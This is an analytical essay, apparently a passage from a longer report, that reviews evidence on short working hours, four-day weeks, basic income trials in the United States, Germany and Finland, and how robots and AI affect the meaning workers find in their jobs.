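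Kamerāde says in Inverse's *The "Effective Dose" of Work You Need to Feel Fulfilled* that the results took into account hourly pay, occupation and whether the job was permanent, which matters because jobs with short hours are often badly paid and insecure. But this doesn't remove the effect of choosing to work short hours. Someone who works eight hours a week may be a student, a parent with a well-paid partner, or a semi-retired accountant with a few clients. *Shorter Working Week and Workers' Well-Being and Mental Health*, a working paper from a related Cambridge project, found that people who worked short hours often said they did so because they wanted freedom and autonomy. People whose employers cut their hours may not benefit in the same way.

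The British data and the experiment in Bangladesh are together fairly good evidence that a little work is better for mental health than none. The experiment supports the British findings because researchers decided at random who got a short job. But its participants were desperate for work, while the British data cover a rich country where most people have other things to do. The evidence that eight hours a week is as good as forty is weaker and comes only from Britain.

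Even if the British results are right about mental health, they may not apply to meaning. A nurse can feel useful in one shift a week, but she would find it harder to become good at the job or get to know her patients. British part-time workers find their work about as meaningful as full-time workers do, but most of them work far more than eight hours a week. Job quality matters too. Senhu Wang, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2019) that jobs in which people are "disrespected or subject to insecure or zero-hours contracts" do not bring the same benefits.

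### Four-day weeks and sharing out the work

Many employers have tried a more modest reduction, from five days a week to four with no cut in pay. In 2025 Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries, most of them English-speaking. They surveyed employees before the change and six months after it, and compared them with 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours.

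Employees at the organizations that changed worked about five fewer hours a week on average. They reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental health, and a smaller improvement in physical health. Those whose own hours fell by eight or more a week improved the most. Sleeping better, being less tired and feeling more able to do their job well explained part of the gains.

The organizations volunteered, so they probably had managers who cared about their staff and work that was easy to rearrange. Giving staff an extra day off would be harder in a hospital ward or a warehouse that has to cover every hour of the week. The employees also knew they were in a trial and had reason to want it to succeed, because a favorable result could make the extra day off permanent. There were few comparison companies, and they were not chosen at random. These problems make the size of the benefits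 uncertain, although people very likely do enjoy an extra day off at full pay.

Four-day-week trials provide little evidence about unemployment, because everyone in them had a job. Most of the organizations also prepared by cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time, so that the same staff could do the same work in fewer hours. This helps the staff but creates no jobs. To share out work, an employer would have to hire more people to cover the hours that existing staff no longer worked.

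According to the University of Cambridge, its researchers argue that if AI and robots replace much of today's paid work, governments should keep nearly all adults in jobs with far shorter hours instead of relying on a basic income. This would also satisfy the social norm that adults should work, as long as people saw a job with such short hours as a proper one.

Brendan Burchell, another of the researchers, told Medical Xpress that Britain could reach a four-day week within a decade if it used productivity gains to cut hours instead of raising pay. To produce as much in four days as in five, workers would have to become 25% more productive, which means growth of about 2.3% a year for ten years. That is much faster than British productivity has grown since the 2008 financial crisis, but AI could make it possible.

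An eight-hour week would create a larger problem with income. If Maria, the invented care worker, earned £25,000 a year for a 40-hour week, she would earn £5,000 for an eight-hour week at the same hourly wage. To make up the difference, her hourly pay would have to rise fivefold or the government would have to give her £20,000 a year. Sharing out the work could preserve much of what people get from a job besides pay, but the government might still have to pay them almost as much as if they had no job.

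## What happens when people are given money without work

In the Rohingya camps, people given cash instead of a job received it for only eight weeks. Trials in the United States, Germany and Finland paid people for two or three years. American recipients worked slightly less than they otherwise would have, and felt better only in the first year. German recipients mostly kept working, and they still felt better 18 months after the payments stopped. In Finland the payment replaced unemployment benefits and made little difference to whether people found work.

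| | United States | Germany | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2020–2023 | 2021–2024 | 2017–2018 |
| Monthly payment | $1,000 | €1,200 | €560 |
| Effect on income | Added to it | Added to it | Replaced benefits |
| Recipients | 1,000 | 107 | 2,000 |
| Work at the start | 58% had a job | 94% worked for pay | All on unemployment benefits |
| Household size | 3 on average | 1 | Varied |

### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

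The OpenResearch study, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund, enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 whose household income averaged about $29,900 a year. Researchers chose 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, equal to about 40% of that average income. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, which probably helped keep them in the study. After two and a half years, 96% of participants still answered the main survey.

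*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) combined these surveys with employers' wage records and a phone app in which participants logged their days. In the latest revision, from September 2025, recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group. They worked about 1.4 fewer hours a week, or roughly 5% less, and their income apart from the payments was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut back by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by 29 cents.

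Most of the reduction in hours came from people having no job rather than working shorter weeks. If 4 in every 100 people go without a 40-hour job, average hours fall by 1.6 a week, which is enough to account for the whole reduction. Many low-paid jobs have fixed hours, so people who want to work a little less may have to either accept those hours or go without the job. At the start of the study, 44% of those in work would have preferred more or fewer hours. Recipients also took longer to find their next job. Their spells out of work averaged 8.6 months, compared with 7.8 months in the comparison group.

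Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They also traveled more, but they did not spend noticeably more time on exercise, job hunting, improving their skills or, even if they were parents, childcare. Recipients in their twenties may have studied more, though this could be chance, and recipients overall did not earn more degrees. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but were not clearly more likely to start one.

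The payments did not lead people to better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues asked 35 questions about job quality, on topics such as pay, stability, treatment by the boss and satisfaction, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out even a small improvement. Recipients were somewhat more likely to say they would only accept interesting or meaningful work, but with so many questions, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. They applied for the same kinds of jobs as everyone else. An extra $1,000 a month lets a warehouse worker wait for something better, but the jobs open to her may all be much the same.

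Recipients' life satisfaction and mood improved in the first year. Although the payments continued, the improvement had shrunk by the second year, and by the end recipients were, if anything, slightly less happy than the comparison group. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found the same pattern in the study's health data. Recipients were much less stressed and better able to afford food at first, but these gains were short-lived, and their mental health was no better after the first year.

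Vivalt and colleagues link the fading to the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to get used to good fortune. But the first year was also the worst of the pandemic, when extra money may have relieved more worry than usual. Fear of losing the payments could explain low spirits in the third year, but is less likely to explain the decline in the second.

### Twelve hundred euros a month in Germany

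The German trial was much smaller, and its participants were better off. More than two million people applied. The researchers selected people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. A charity that supports basic income, Mein Grundeinkommen, paid 107 of them €1,200 a month, tax free, for three years. This raised their incomes by 46% to 110%. The comparison group had 1,580 people.

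*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) used social security records to check what participants said about their work. Recipients were almost exactly as likely to have a job as the comparison group. About 3% seem to have moved from full-time to part-time work, and recipients reported working 1.3 fewer hours a week, though neither change is clearly different from zero. The share who were studying or training rose by a similarly small and uncertain amount.

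Recipients moved to new employers slightly less often than the comparison group, though this could be chance. Bernhard and colleagues had expected them to move to jobs that paid less but suited them better. Recipients also put less effort into looking, sending about one job application every six months while the comparison group sent one and a half. Both groups said they would accept a pay cut of about 11% before quitting their current job, so a generous second income did not make people any readier to leave.

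Work satisfaction did rise, but only in the second half of the trial. The increase was about 0.23 standard deviations and was still there 18 months after the payments ended. Some recipients may have arranged shorter hours or found it easier to refuse unpleasant tasks when they could afford to leave. This is the best sign from the three trials that cash can improve people's experience of work, although being satisfied with a job is different from finding it meaningful.

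Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency*, found larger effects on the rest of people's lives. During the payments, recipients' mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, and their general life satisfaction by 0.35. They also felt more in control of their lives, spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends and probably slept more. They volunteered for 1.3 hours a week, against 0.9 in the comparison group, but with so few recipients this difference may be due to chance. Time spent with family or on education did not clearly change.

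Participants also rated how meaningful their life was, which bears more directly on what could replace work. Recipients' sense of purpose improved by 0.25 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, but more than half of that difference came from a fall in the comparison group. Recipients had also started with a slightly weaker sense of purpose, and the effect is only weakly significant without an adjustment for this. Cash may well have given people more purpose, but the evidence is weaker than for mental health.

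The gains lasted after the payments ended, except that recipients' greater satisfaction with their income faded. On an index of mental health, purpose and life satisfaction, recipients scored 0.38 higher than the comparison group during the payments and 0.36 higher a year and a half later. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that recipients had built better habits and friendships that no longer depended on the money. Savings may also have helped. Recipients saved about €450 a month more than the comparison group, or roughly €16,000 over three years, so many were still better off after the last payment.

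The results may be exaggerated for two reasons. Recipients knew that a group campaigning for basic income was paying them, and they may have wanted the trial to succeed. The comparison group knew that they had missed out on €43,200, which may have made them less happy. Bohmann and colleagues reply that recipients were no more in favor of basic income than the others, and that the comparison group's mental health did not get worse. These replies are fairly convincing, but some exaggeration is still possible.

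### Replacing unemployment benefits in Finland

In Finland's trial, the social insurance agency, Kela, randomly chose 2,000 people on basic unemployment benefits and paid them €560 a month for two years in place of benefits worth about the same. They no longer had to look for work, and they kept the payment if they found a job. The trial therefore tested whether the rules attached to benefits were keeping people out of work.

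The payments seem to have had little effect on whether recipients worked. Bernhard and colleagues cite an evaluation by Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen (2022), which found no effect on employment in the first year. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for unemployed people, which affected the two groups differently.

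Near the end of the trial, recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for people on ordinary benefits. If that difference is real, security and freedom from paperwork improved people's lives without raising their incomes. But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey, and nobody was surveyed before the trial. A single survey also can't show whether a gain lasted. In interviews, some recipients said the payment had helped them volunteer or care for relatives, but the interviews can't show how common this was, or whether recipients who found work had more meaningful jobs.

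### Small and large pilots in the United States

American cities and charities have run many other trials. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 52 have published results for individuals, and 30 of those assigned the payments at random and reported employment. These 30 paid an average of about $600 a month for 19 months, so the OpenResearch trial paid more and lasted longer than average.

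On average, employment rose by 0.8 percentage points in the 30 pilots. The results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20, and the small size of many pilots seems to be an important reason for the spread. Half of them paid 151 people or fewer. Suppose a pilot pays 150 people and compares them with 150 others, and about half of each group would normally have a job. Chance alone could easily move the result by 11 points in either direction. If the cash actually reduced employment by 4 points, the measured change could be anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 7.

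| Pilot | Recipients | Change in share employed |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | −4 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | 695 | −5 points |
| Average of these four | | −3.2 points |
| Average of the 26 smaller pilots | 100 to 402 each | +1.4 points |

Corinth and Mayhew note that there is no inherent reason for cash to have a different effect in a large trial than in a small one. But the estimates from the large pilots are more precise, and better-funded studies may also collect better data. The average for the four large pilots is consistent with earlier research on how extra income affects work, unlike the gains in many of the small pilots. Corinth and Mayhew still advise caution about all the pilots.

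Large pilots can be unreliable too. The Los Angeles pilot lost 55% of its original participants, compared with an average of 37% among pilots where the loss can be calculated. If people who found work were more or less likely to keep answering surveys, the result could be too high or too low. Chelsea, the one large pilot with no fall in employment, paid only about $400 a month for nine months. Weighting all 30 pilots by their number of recipients gives an average fall in employment of about 0.4 points, so the case for a larger effect depends on trusting the biggest studies much more than the rest. That trust seems justified for OpenResearch, which had wage records and high response rates.

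### Why the trials disagree

The American and German trials produced compatible estimates of the effect on work, although their results seem to contradict each other. The table shows these estimates with their 95% confidence intervals.

| Effect of the payments | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in work | −3.9 points (−7.2 to −0.6) | −0.3 points (−5.2 to +4.6) |
| Hours worked per week | −1.4 (−2.6 to −0.2) | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.6) |

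The reduction in hours was almost the same in both countries. With only 107 recipients, the German trial could easily have missed a fall in employment as large as the American one. The trials therefore do not show that Germans keep working when they receive cash and Americans do not.

The German and American findings on wellbeing conflict. Mental health probably improved by at least 0.16 standard deviations in the German study, while the American results rule out a lasting improvement of more than about 0.03. Based on income alone, an extra $1,000 should have helped the Americans more, because they were poorer.

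Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is that each German recipient had the whole €1,200 to themselves. The American payment of $1,000 went to households of three people on average, or about $333 per person, and recipients may have had to spend it on family needs such as car repairs and overdue bills. German recipients could put theirs toward travel, a course or savings. They also had health insurance and a stronger safety net, so they could use more of the money to change how they lived. This explanation fits how people used the money, since the Germans saved over a third of it while the Americans built up little or no savings. Comparing Americans who lived alone with those who had families would test it more directly.

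Bohmann and colleagues also suggest that the Americans lost some of the benefits of having a job, such as routine and company, because fewer of them worked. That loss can explain only a small part of the difference. Even if mental health fell by a full standard deviation for each of the 4 in 100 people who were without a job because of the payments, the average would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations.

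The share of participants who had jobs at the start could matter more. Nearly all the Germans had jobs, so they already had whatever work provides besides pay, and the cash added security and free time. Over 40% of the Americans had no job, and cash could not give them colleagues or a role. If this is an important reason for the difference, cash helps people more when it adds to work than when it replaces it. The Rohingya experiment supports this, since cash alone did little for the mental health of people without jobs. But the American and German participants differed in so many other ways that the trials can't show whether employment explains the different results.

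The pandemic is a less likely explanation for why the German gains lasted and the American ones did not, because both trials began during it. It may still have affected how much people worked. American households received up to $3,200 per adult in emergency payments in 2020 and 2021, and many parents also received monthly child payments. People with that money in the bank may have responded differently to another $1,000. Corinth and Mayhew found no clear relationship between a pilot's timing and its effect on employment, but none of the pilots ended before the pandemic, so there is no normal period to compare them with.

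Finland's result differs because its recipients got no increase in income, so they had no extra money to spend on leisure and little reason to work less. Corinth and Mayhew found no sign that employment fell more in American pilots with larger payments relative to income, though most of those pilots were too small to show such a pattern.

### What the trials can't show about a world with little work

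In the American and German trials, people could receive the money, keep their wages and choose how much to work. If Maria, the invented care worker, had taken part, she could have used the payment to drop a night shift and see more of her children, while the residents still depended on her for the rest of the week. If a machine took over her job, the payment would replace her wages and she would have no shifts left. The trials don't show how people feel when they have cash and nobody needs them to work.

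The payments were also too small for most people to live on. In the American trial, $12,000 a year had to help support a household of three. In Germany, €1,200 a month was close to the poverty line for a person living alone, so quitting work would have meant a much lower standard of living. Recipients may have kept working as much because they needed the money as because they were attached to their jobs.

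Recipients knew when the payments would end. A 30-year-old who leaves a career for three years has to explain the absence to employers, and she may never catch up. Participants seem to have planned for this. In the German trial, the shift to part-time work came mostly in the middle of the three years and shrank toward the end. American recipients took more steps to find a job in the final year, and the gap in employment between them and the control group narrowed. A lifelong payment would probably reduce work more, and it might lead more people to retrain, since they would have longer to benefit from it.

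A permanent payment could also change wellbeing, but the direction is harder to predict. Recipients would no longer worry about the payments ending, and they could commit to raising children, caring for a parent or running a club. They might also get used to the money, as the Americans seem to have done within two years.

Few of the recipients' neighbors received anything, so the trials could not change what people around them expected. A recipient who quit her job still lived among people who worked, and she may have felt their disapproval. If everyone received a basic income and many people had no job, that disapproval might weaken. Corinth and Mayhew think a permanent, universal payment is more likely than a pilot to change norms about work and other values that could affect upward mobility, but they do not predict in which direction.

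Vivalt and colleagues cite a companion study in which the American cash recipients seemed to value work more than the comparison group did, and to have a lower opinion of people who did not work. Perhaps people who receive money without working feel they need to show that they are not idle. If a national program had the same effect, people who could not find a job might feel worse about being unemployed, at least at first.

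Small trials also leave prices, wages and taxes unchanged. A charity paid for the German trial, but a government would have to raise taxes or cut other spending to pay everyone, and some people would lose more than they gained. If many workers cut their hours at once, employers might raise wages or automate faster. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that a trial with 107 recipients in a country of more than 80 million can't measure these effects.

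Paying every resident of a town for a decade or more would remove some of these limits. It still would not show what happens when there is little work anywhere, because residents could look for jobs in the next town. To study AI displacement, it may be more useful to pay some people who have just lost their jobs, offer others a job instead, and follow both groups for years.

### What supporters and critics conclude

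Supporters of basic income emphasize that most people kept working. *Debunking the Social Hammock Myth*, from the European campaign network UBIE, presents the German results as a reply to the fear that people will live off the state instead of working. FRIBIS, a basic income research institute at the University of Freiburg, writes that recipients were just as willing to work and changed jobs more often. The German data fit the claim about willingness to work, but the claim about job changes is doubtful because social security records show slightly fewer moves to new employers. Those records would not capture changes of role within a company, however.

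American campaigners make a similar argument from the small pilots. Mayors for a Guaranteed Income, which supports and funds pilots, has said that twenty studies show increased employment and other benefits, in a statement cited by Corinth and Mayhew. Cash could help some people work, for example by paying for childcare or a car repair. But when OpenResearch asked about such obstacles, it found that the payments did not significantly reduce them, so the gains in the small pilots are probably due at least partly to chance and missing answers.

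Other supporters care less about employment than about choice. Elizabeth Rhodes, who directs research at OpenResearch, argues in Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024) that the money gave people the flexibility to meet their needs and goals. One person may use it to leave a bad neighborhood and another to spend the summer with her children, and both may be better off even though the average across recipients shows little change. This is a reasonable argument for cash, but if people were using their new choices to live better lives, one would expect at least some lasting improvement in how they rated those lives, and the American trial found none.

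Critics point to that disappointing result. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Money for Nothing* calls the American findings on income and health "sobering". Sarah Miller, who led the health study, told Route Fifty that governments that want to improve health should start with health policies. Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients used their extra time mostly for leisure, so more study or care did not offset the reduction in paid work. But an hour's rest still benefits a tired parent, even if it does not count as productive.

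In Germany, lower earnings would reduce tax and social insurance revenue by an estimated €94 a month for each recipient, about 8% of the payment, though the true figure could be zero. In the United States, households' income from other sources fell by 29 cents for every dollar they received. The two figures can't be compared directly because the American one measures lost income rather than lost tax revenue. Critics can fairly say that a national program would cost more than the payments alone, but the German estimate suggests the extra cost would be modest.

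Both sides argue mainly about whether cash makes people work less. That matters while employers need workers and taxes on wages pay for public services. If AI did most of the work, it would matter much less, and people who were happy to quit would free up jobs for those who wanted them. But the German results would be less reassuring, because nearly all the people who felt better with a basic income also had jobs.

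## How AI changes the meaning of jobs that remain

Many people will keep their jobs while AI takes over some of their tasks, and what the job means to them will depend on which tasks they lose. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans describes, for example, a lawyer who no longer spends hours reviewing routine documents and has more time to understand clients and test a strategy. But AI could also propose the strategy and leave the lawyer to check its references, which she might enjoy much less.

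Which tasks machines take over also affects pay. Autor and Thompson (2026) explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when machines take over the simpler tasks in an occupation, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and wages rise. When machines take over the most complex tasks, the remaining work requires less expertise. But pay is a poor guide to meaning here too. If a shop assistant's easiest task is chatting with regular customers, automating it could make her job more skilled and better paid but less enjoyable.

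### Industrial robots in Europe

The best earlier evidence concerns industrial robots, which mostly do routine physical tasks such as welding and packing. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) studied 26,083 workers in 14 industries and 20 countries, using the European Working Conditions Survey from 2010, 2015 and 2021. It measured meaning with the survey's questions about useful work and work well done, and compared it with each industry's recent growth in robots per 10,000 workers.

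Workers in industries that added more robots found their work less meaningful. Those industries may have had other problems that made work feel worse, so Nikolova and colleagues also predicted each industry's robot growth from robot growth in the same industry in other countries. The estimated loss of meaning was larger with this method. But the method can't rule out problems that affected an industry across Europe, such as a slump in car sales.

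Robots probably reduce the meaning people find in work by less than Nikolova and colleagues suggest. They calculate that meaning would fall by 6.8% if food and drink manufacturers went from 74 robots per 10,000 workers to the car industry's 629. Because this is a 750% increase, they multiplied the effect of a 1% increase by 750. But their model uses something close to the logarithm of robot growth, so each doubling has about the same effect. Calculated that way, meaning would fall by about 2%, or 1 point on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. That would move a typical worker from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

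The loss of meaning did not clearly depend on workers' tasks, skills, age or sex. Autonomy, one of the main sources of meaning, fell mostly among people with repetitive tasks, and did not fall among those who worked with computers. Nikolova and colleagues take computer work as a sign that people control the machines around them. This is plausible, but the survey had no question about whether people worked with robots. It also left out anyone who had lost a job to a robot and not found another.

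Averages can also hide opposite effects on people in the same workplace. Nikolova and colleagues describe a case study by Michael Barrett and others of a hospital pharmacy that installed a robot to dispense drugs. The pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients, which made their work more interesting. Their assistants, who used to select and deliver the medicines, now only loaded them into the robot and no longer needed to know where everything was. The technicians, who had once done similar work to the assistants, gained status because the robot often stopped and only they were allowed to fix it, although some of the assistants also knew how.

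### Which tasks workers want AI to do

AI can do many of the office tasks that industrial robots could not. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) examines which of these tasks workers would like to hand over. Between January and May 2025, the Stanford team surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 computer tasks in 104 occupations. Workers first considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether automating it might threaten their job. They then rated how much they would want AI to do the whole task, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

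The average rating was above 3 ("moderately") for 46% of tasks. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6% averaged 2 or less. Among workers who gave a rating of 3 or higher, 69% said automation would free up time for high-value work, 47% said the task was repetitive, and about a quarter said it was stressful.

Workers in arts, design and media were much less willing to have their tasks automated, with only 17% of tasks averaging above 3. One wanted AI to make the work less tedious but added "No content creation". Across all occupations, people were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was only −0.28. Enjoyment accounts for roughly 8% of the variation, so many people would hand over a task they like or keep one they don't.

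AI won't necessarily take over the unwelcome tasks first. Shao and colleagues asked 52 AI experts how well existing systems could do each task, and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with how much workers wanted the task automated. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. AI has improved a great deal since early 2025, so it can probably now do more of the tasks that workers want to keep.

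Shao and colleagues recruited their survey participants through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most workers. The survey also covered only tasks that people do on a computer, which excludes most of what a cleaner or care assistant does.

Workers who hope for more high-value work also assume that they will get to choose how to use the time AI saves. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds no link between how much time AI users saved and how much their output changed, and suggests that workers take some of the benefit as leisure. Many people would welcome that, but an employer who notices the spare time may fill it with more of the same work or decide they need fewer people.

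### Whether AI threatens the enjoyable tasks

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether the tasks AI can do are the ones people enjoy. They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer tasks they knew well, using 33 questions such as whether a task was pointless, whether it required new ideas and how happy it made them. To cover 10,131 tasks, the researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, answer the same questions in the role of a worker.

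A task counted as exposed to AI if it ranked in the top quarter of an index based on AI patents. Exposure here means that AI could plausibly do the task or speed it up substantially, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Exposed tasks scored higher than less exposed ones on creativity, happiness and freedom to decide how to do the work, but lower on emotional awareness, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection.

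These results are weaker evidence about meaning than about enjoyment. Only seven of the 33 questions showed a clear difference of at least 0.1 points on the five-point scale, and those seven did not include the question about whether a task felt meaningful or worthwhile, or any of the questions about pointlessness. AI may therefore threaten some of the pleasure and freedom people have at work without especially affecting what they find meaningful.

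Relying on GPT-4o is also risky. Its ratings differed from workers' ratings by an average of 1.1 points, only slightly more than workers differed from one another. But if it has a bias toward linking creative tasks with happiness, that bias could affect thousands of ratings and produce a difference of 0.1. When Ranjit and colleagues used only the human ratings, all seven differences remained except the one for creativity. The finding about happiness and freedom is therefore more reliable than the one about creativity.

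Comparing whole occupations gives a similar result. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) combined workers' ratings of how satisfying and meaningful their jobs were with two estimates of which jobs machines could do. By the 2013 estimate, the jobs that were easiest to automate were less satisfying and meaningful than others. By the 2023 estimate, which took language models into account, this relationship had disappeared, so the jobs most exposed to AI seem to be about as meaningful as the rest.

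That paper lists teachers and therapists among the people whose tasks AI could automate, while Ranjit and colleagues find that work in education and health care is relatively protected where it depends on relationships. Both can be right because each occupation involves many tasks. AI might write a teacher's worksheets but be much less able to help a pupil whose parents are separating. Teachers would probably lose little meaning if AI took over only the worksheets, unless they took pride in writing them.

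### How people who use AI feel about their jobs

Exposure to AI poorly predicts who uses it. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.3% of conversations with Anthropic's Claude in the winter of 2024–25. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) analyzed surveys of more than 30,000 American employees and found that the share who used AI frequently rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. The share was above 40% among senior leaders but only a little above 20% among staff who managed nobody.

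This difference makes it hard to tell how AI affects people's feelings about work, because senior staff tend to have more autonomy anyway. ADP Research found that Americans who used AI daily or almost daily were the most engaged and motivated, but felt less connected to their colleagues and were more likely to be thinking of leaving. Ambitious people may be quicker to try new tools and to change jobs.

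Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-being*, found no consistent link between how intensively people in Finland used AI and their job satisfaction. People who worked with AI themselves were more engaged, especially if it was essential to their job. The data are nationally representative, and some follow the same people over time, but they cover 2018 to 2023, so most predate ChatGPT and similar tools.

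More recent results for life satisfaction are mixed. In a 2026 survey of employed Americans, *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* found that people who used AI for more kinds of tasks were slightly more satisfied with their lives. Each standard deviation of AI use was associated with 0.11 standard deviations more life satisfaction, after adjusting for factors including occupation, income and remote work. But *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 EU employees, found slightly lower life satisfaction among those more exposed to AI at work.

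The two studies may have found opposite results because they measured different things. The American one counted the tasks for which people used AI, while the European one included software that assigns work to employees and tracks what they do. Asking AI for ideas gives a marketing manager another tool, but a warehouse worker loses some autonomy when the employer uses AI to time each trip to the shelves. Both associations are small, and neither study shows that AI caused the difference.

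Better evidence about how people use AI comes from an experiment in which participants did writing tasks from their own occupations without AI, by copying what AI wrote, or by writing a draft and then using AI to improve it. According to beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, copying made people feel less capable and find the work less meaningful, even after they went back to working without AI. People who wrote the first draft themselves found the work about as meaningful as those who did not use AI.

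Copying also made the work more enjoyable and satisfying at first, but this benefit reversed when people returned to working by hand. A company that surveys its staff a week after introducing AI could therefore find them happier with their jobs even though the work has become less meaningful. The experiment can't show whether people would adapt over months of use, or find meaning in something else, such as choosing what the AI should write about.

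A widely quoted result on AI and job satisfaction should not be used as evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, reported that an AI tool made materials scientists more productive but less satisfied with their work. MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data.

### When a machine could do the job

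Workers might find their jobs less meaningful even if AI never takes over any of their tasks. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, modeled workers who value two things besides pay: producing something useful, and knowing that it depends on them. If a machine can credibly do the same work, the second becomes less valuable, even if the employer never buys the machine.

Suppose a translator produces work worth £38,000 a year to her employer. She values doing useful work at £4,000 a year and being needed at £5,000. She could earn £36,000 in another job that would mean nothing to her, so her employer has to pay her at least £27,000. A developer then publicly demonstrates a machine that translates as well as she does, and the value she places on being needed falls to £1,000. The table shows what happens if she stays.

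| | Before | After, full raise | After, half the raise | After, no raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | £27,000 | £31,000 | £29,000 | £27,000 |
| Value of doing useful work | £4,000 | £4,000 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Value of being needed | £5,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Total value of the job to her | £36,000 | £36,000 | £34,000 | £32,000 |
| Employer's profit from her work | £11,000 | £7,000 | £9,000 | £11,000 |

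If she can easily change jobs, her employer has to raise her pay by £4,000 to keep her. She is then as well off as before, and the employer bears the whole loss. If changing jobs is difficult, or her contract fixes her pay, she may have to accept a smaller raise or none. She then bears some or all of the loss, although official statistics would show her in the same job.

The developer can profit from this loss without making the machine better or cheaper. Suppose that running the machine and checking its work costs £29,000 a year, so the employer would make £9,000 from it before paying the developer. Before the demonstration, the employer made £11,000 from the translator and had no reason to buy the machine. Once she needs a full raise, the employer makes only £7,000 from her and would pay the developer up to £2,000 a year for the machine.

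If the developer charges £2,000, the employer is left with £7,000, which is £4,000 less than before the demonstration. The translator moves to the other job, which is worth the same £36,000 to her. The developer gains only £2,000, so together the developer and employer are £2,000 worse off. Gans calls the harm that the demonstration does to others a "meaning externality". An externality is a harm someone imposes on others without paying for it, such as pollution.

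In this example, a raise that fully makes up for the translator's loss also makes the machine worth buying. If she got no raise, the employer would keep her, but she would be £4,000 worse off.

A better machine could still leave people better off overall. If running and checking it cost only £20,000, it would produce a surplus of £18,000, compared with £11,000 from employing the translator, which includes the value of the meaning she got from her work. Gans therefore distinguishes a machine's quality from its prominence. Better quality increases what the economy produces, while publicity alone only makes human work less valuable to the people who do it.

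The model is theoretical and does not estimate the size of these effects. The translator's £5,000 is invented, and the true figure could be close to zero for many people. Someone who works for the wage loses nothing when a machine becomes able to do the job. Maria, the invented care worker, might also lose little after a demonstration of a care robot, because the residents may still want her in particular.

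Existing evidence supports Gans's model only indirectly. Nikolova and colleagues report that in Schwabe and Castellacci's (2020) study of Norwegian workers, *Automation, workers’ skills and job satisfaction*, the spread of robots made people more afraid of being replaced by machines, and this fear lowered their job satisfaction. But fear of losing an income could explain that result, whereas the worker in Gans's model loses something even if her job is safe. In Jacobs's survey, workers who expected AI to replace them would leave for a slightly lower guaranteed income. Gans's model predicts this, but ordinary pessimism about the future of one's job could also explain it.

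In a direct test, researchers would guarantee everyone's job, show some workers a machine that can do their work, and compare how much pay each group would need to stay.

Gans also describes a reason for employers to automate tasks that workers enjoy, in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (2026). In his theory, people willingly spend unpaid time on tasks they like. An employer who pays by the hour can require a programmer to spend at least ten hours a week testing software, but can't easily stop her from spending extra time polishing code. If the employer thinks she polishes too much, it has a reason to automate the polishing. That reason disappears if the employer can agree a salary with her for a particular mix of tasks. This too is a theory, and nobody has shown how often employers think this way.

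### What employers and governments could change

Employers have the most direct influence, because they decide which tasks people keep. In the pharmacy, managers could have let the assistants repair the robot, which some of them already knew how to do. This would have cost little and given them back some skill and autonomy. Another simple change, suggested by the writing experiment, is to have people write a first draft before they consult AI.

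Ranjit and colleagues make similar proposals for software. People could turn AI on or off at each stage of a task, mark the parts they want to do themselves, and accept or reject suggestions sentence by sentence. These features are easy to build, but people may stop using them under pressure to work faster. If copying an AI draft takes ten minutes and writing one takes an hour, an employer who measures output will probably prefer copying unless the human draft is noticeably better.

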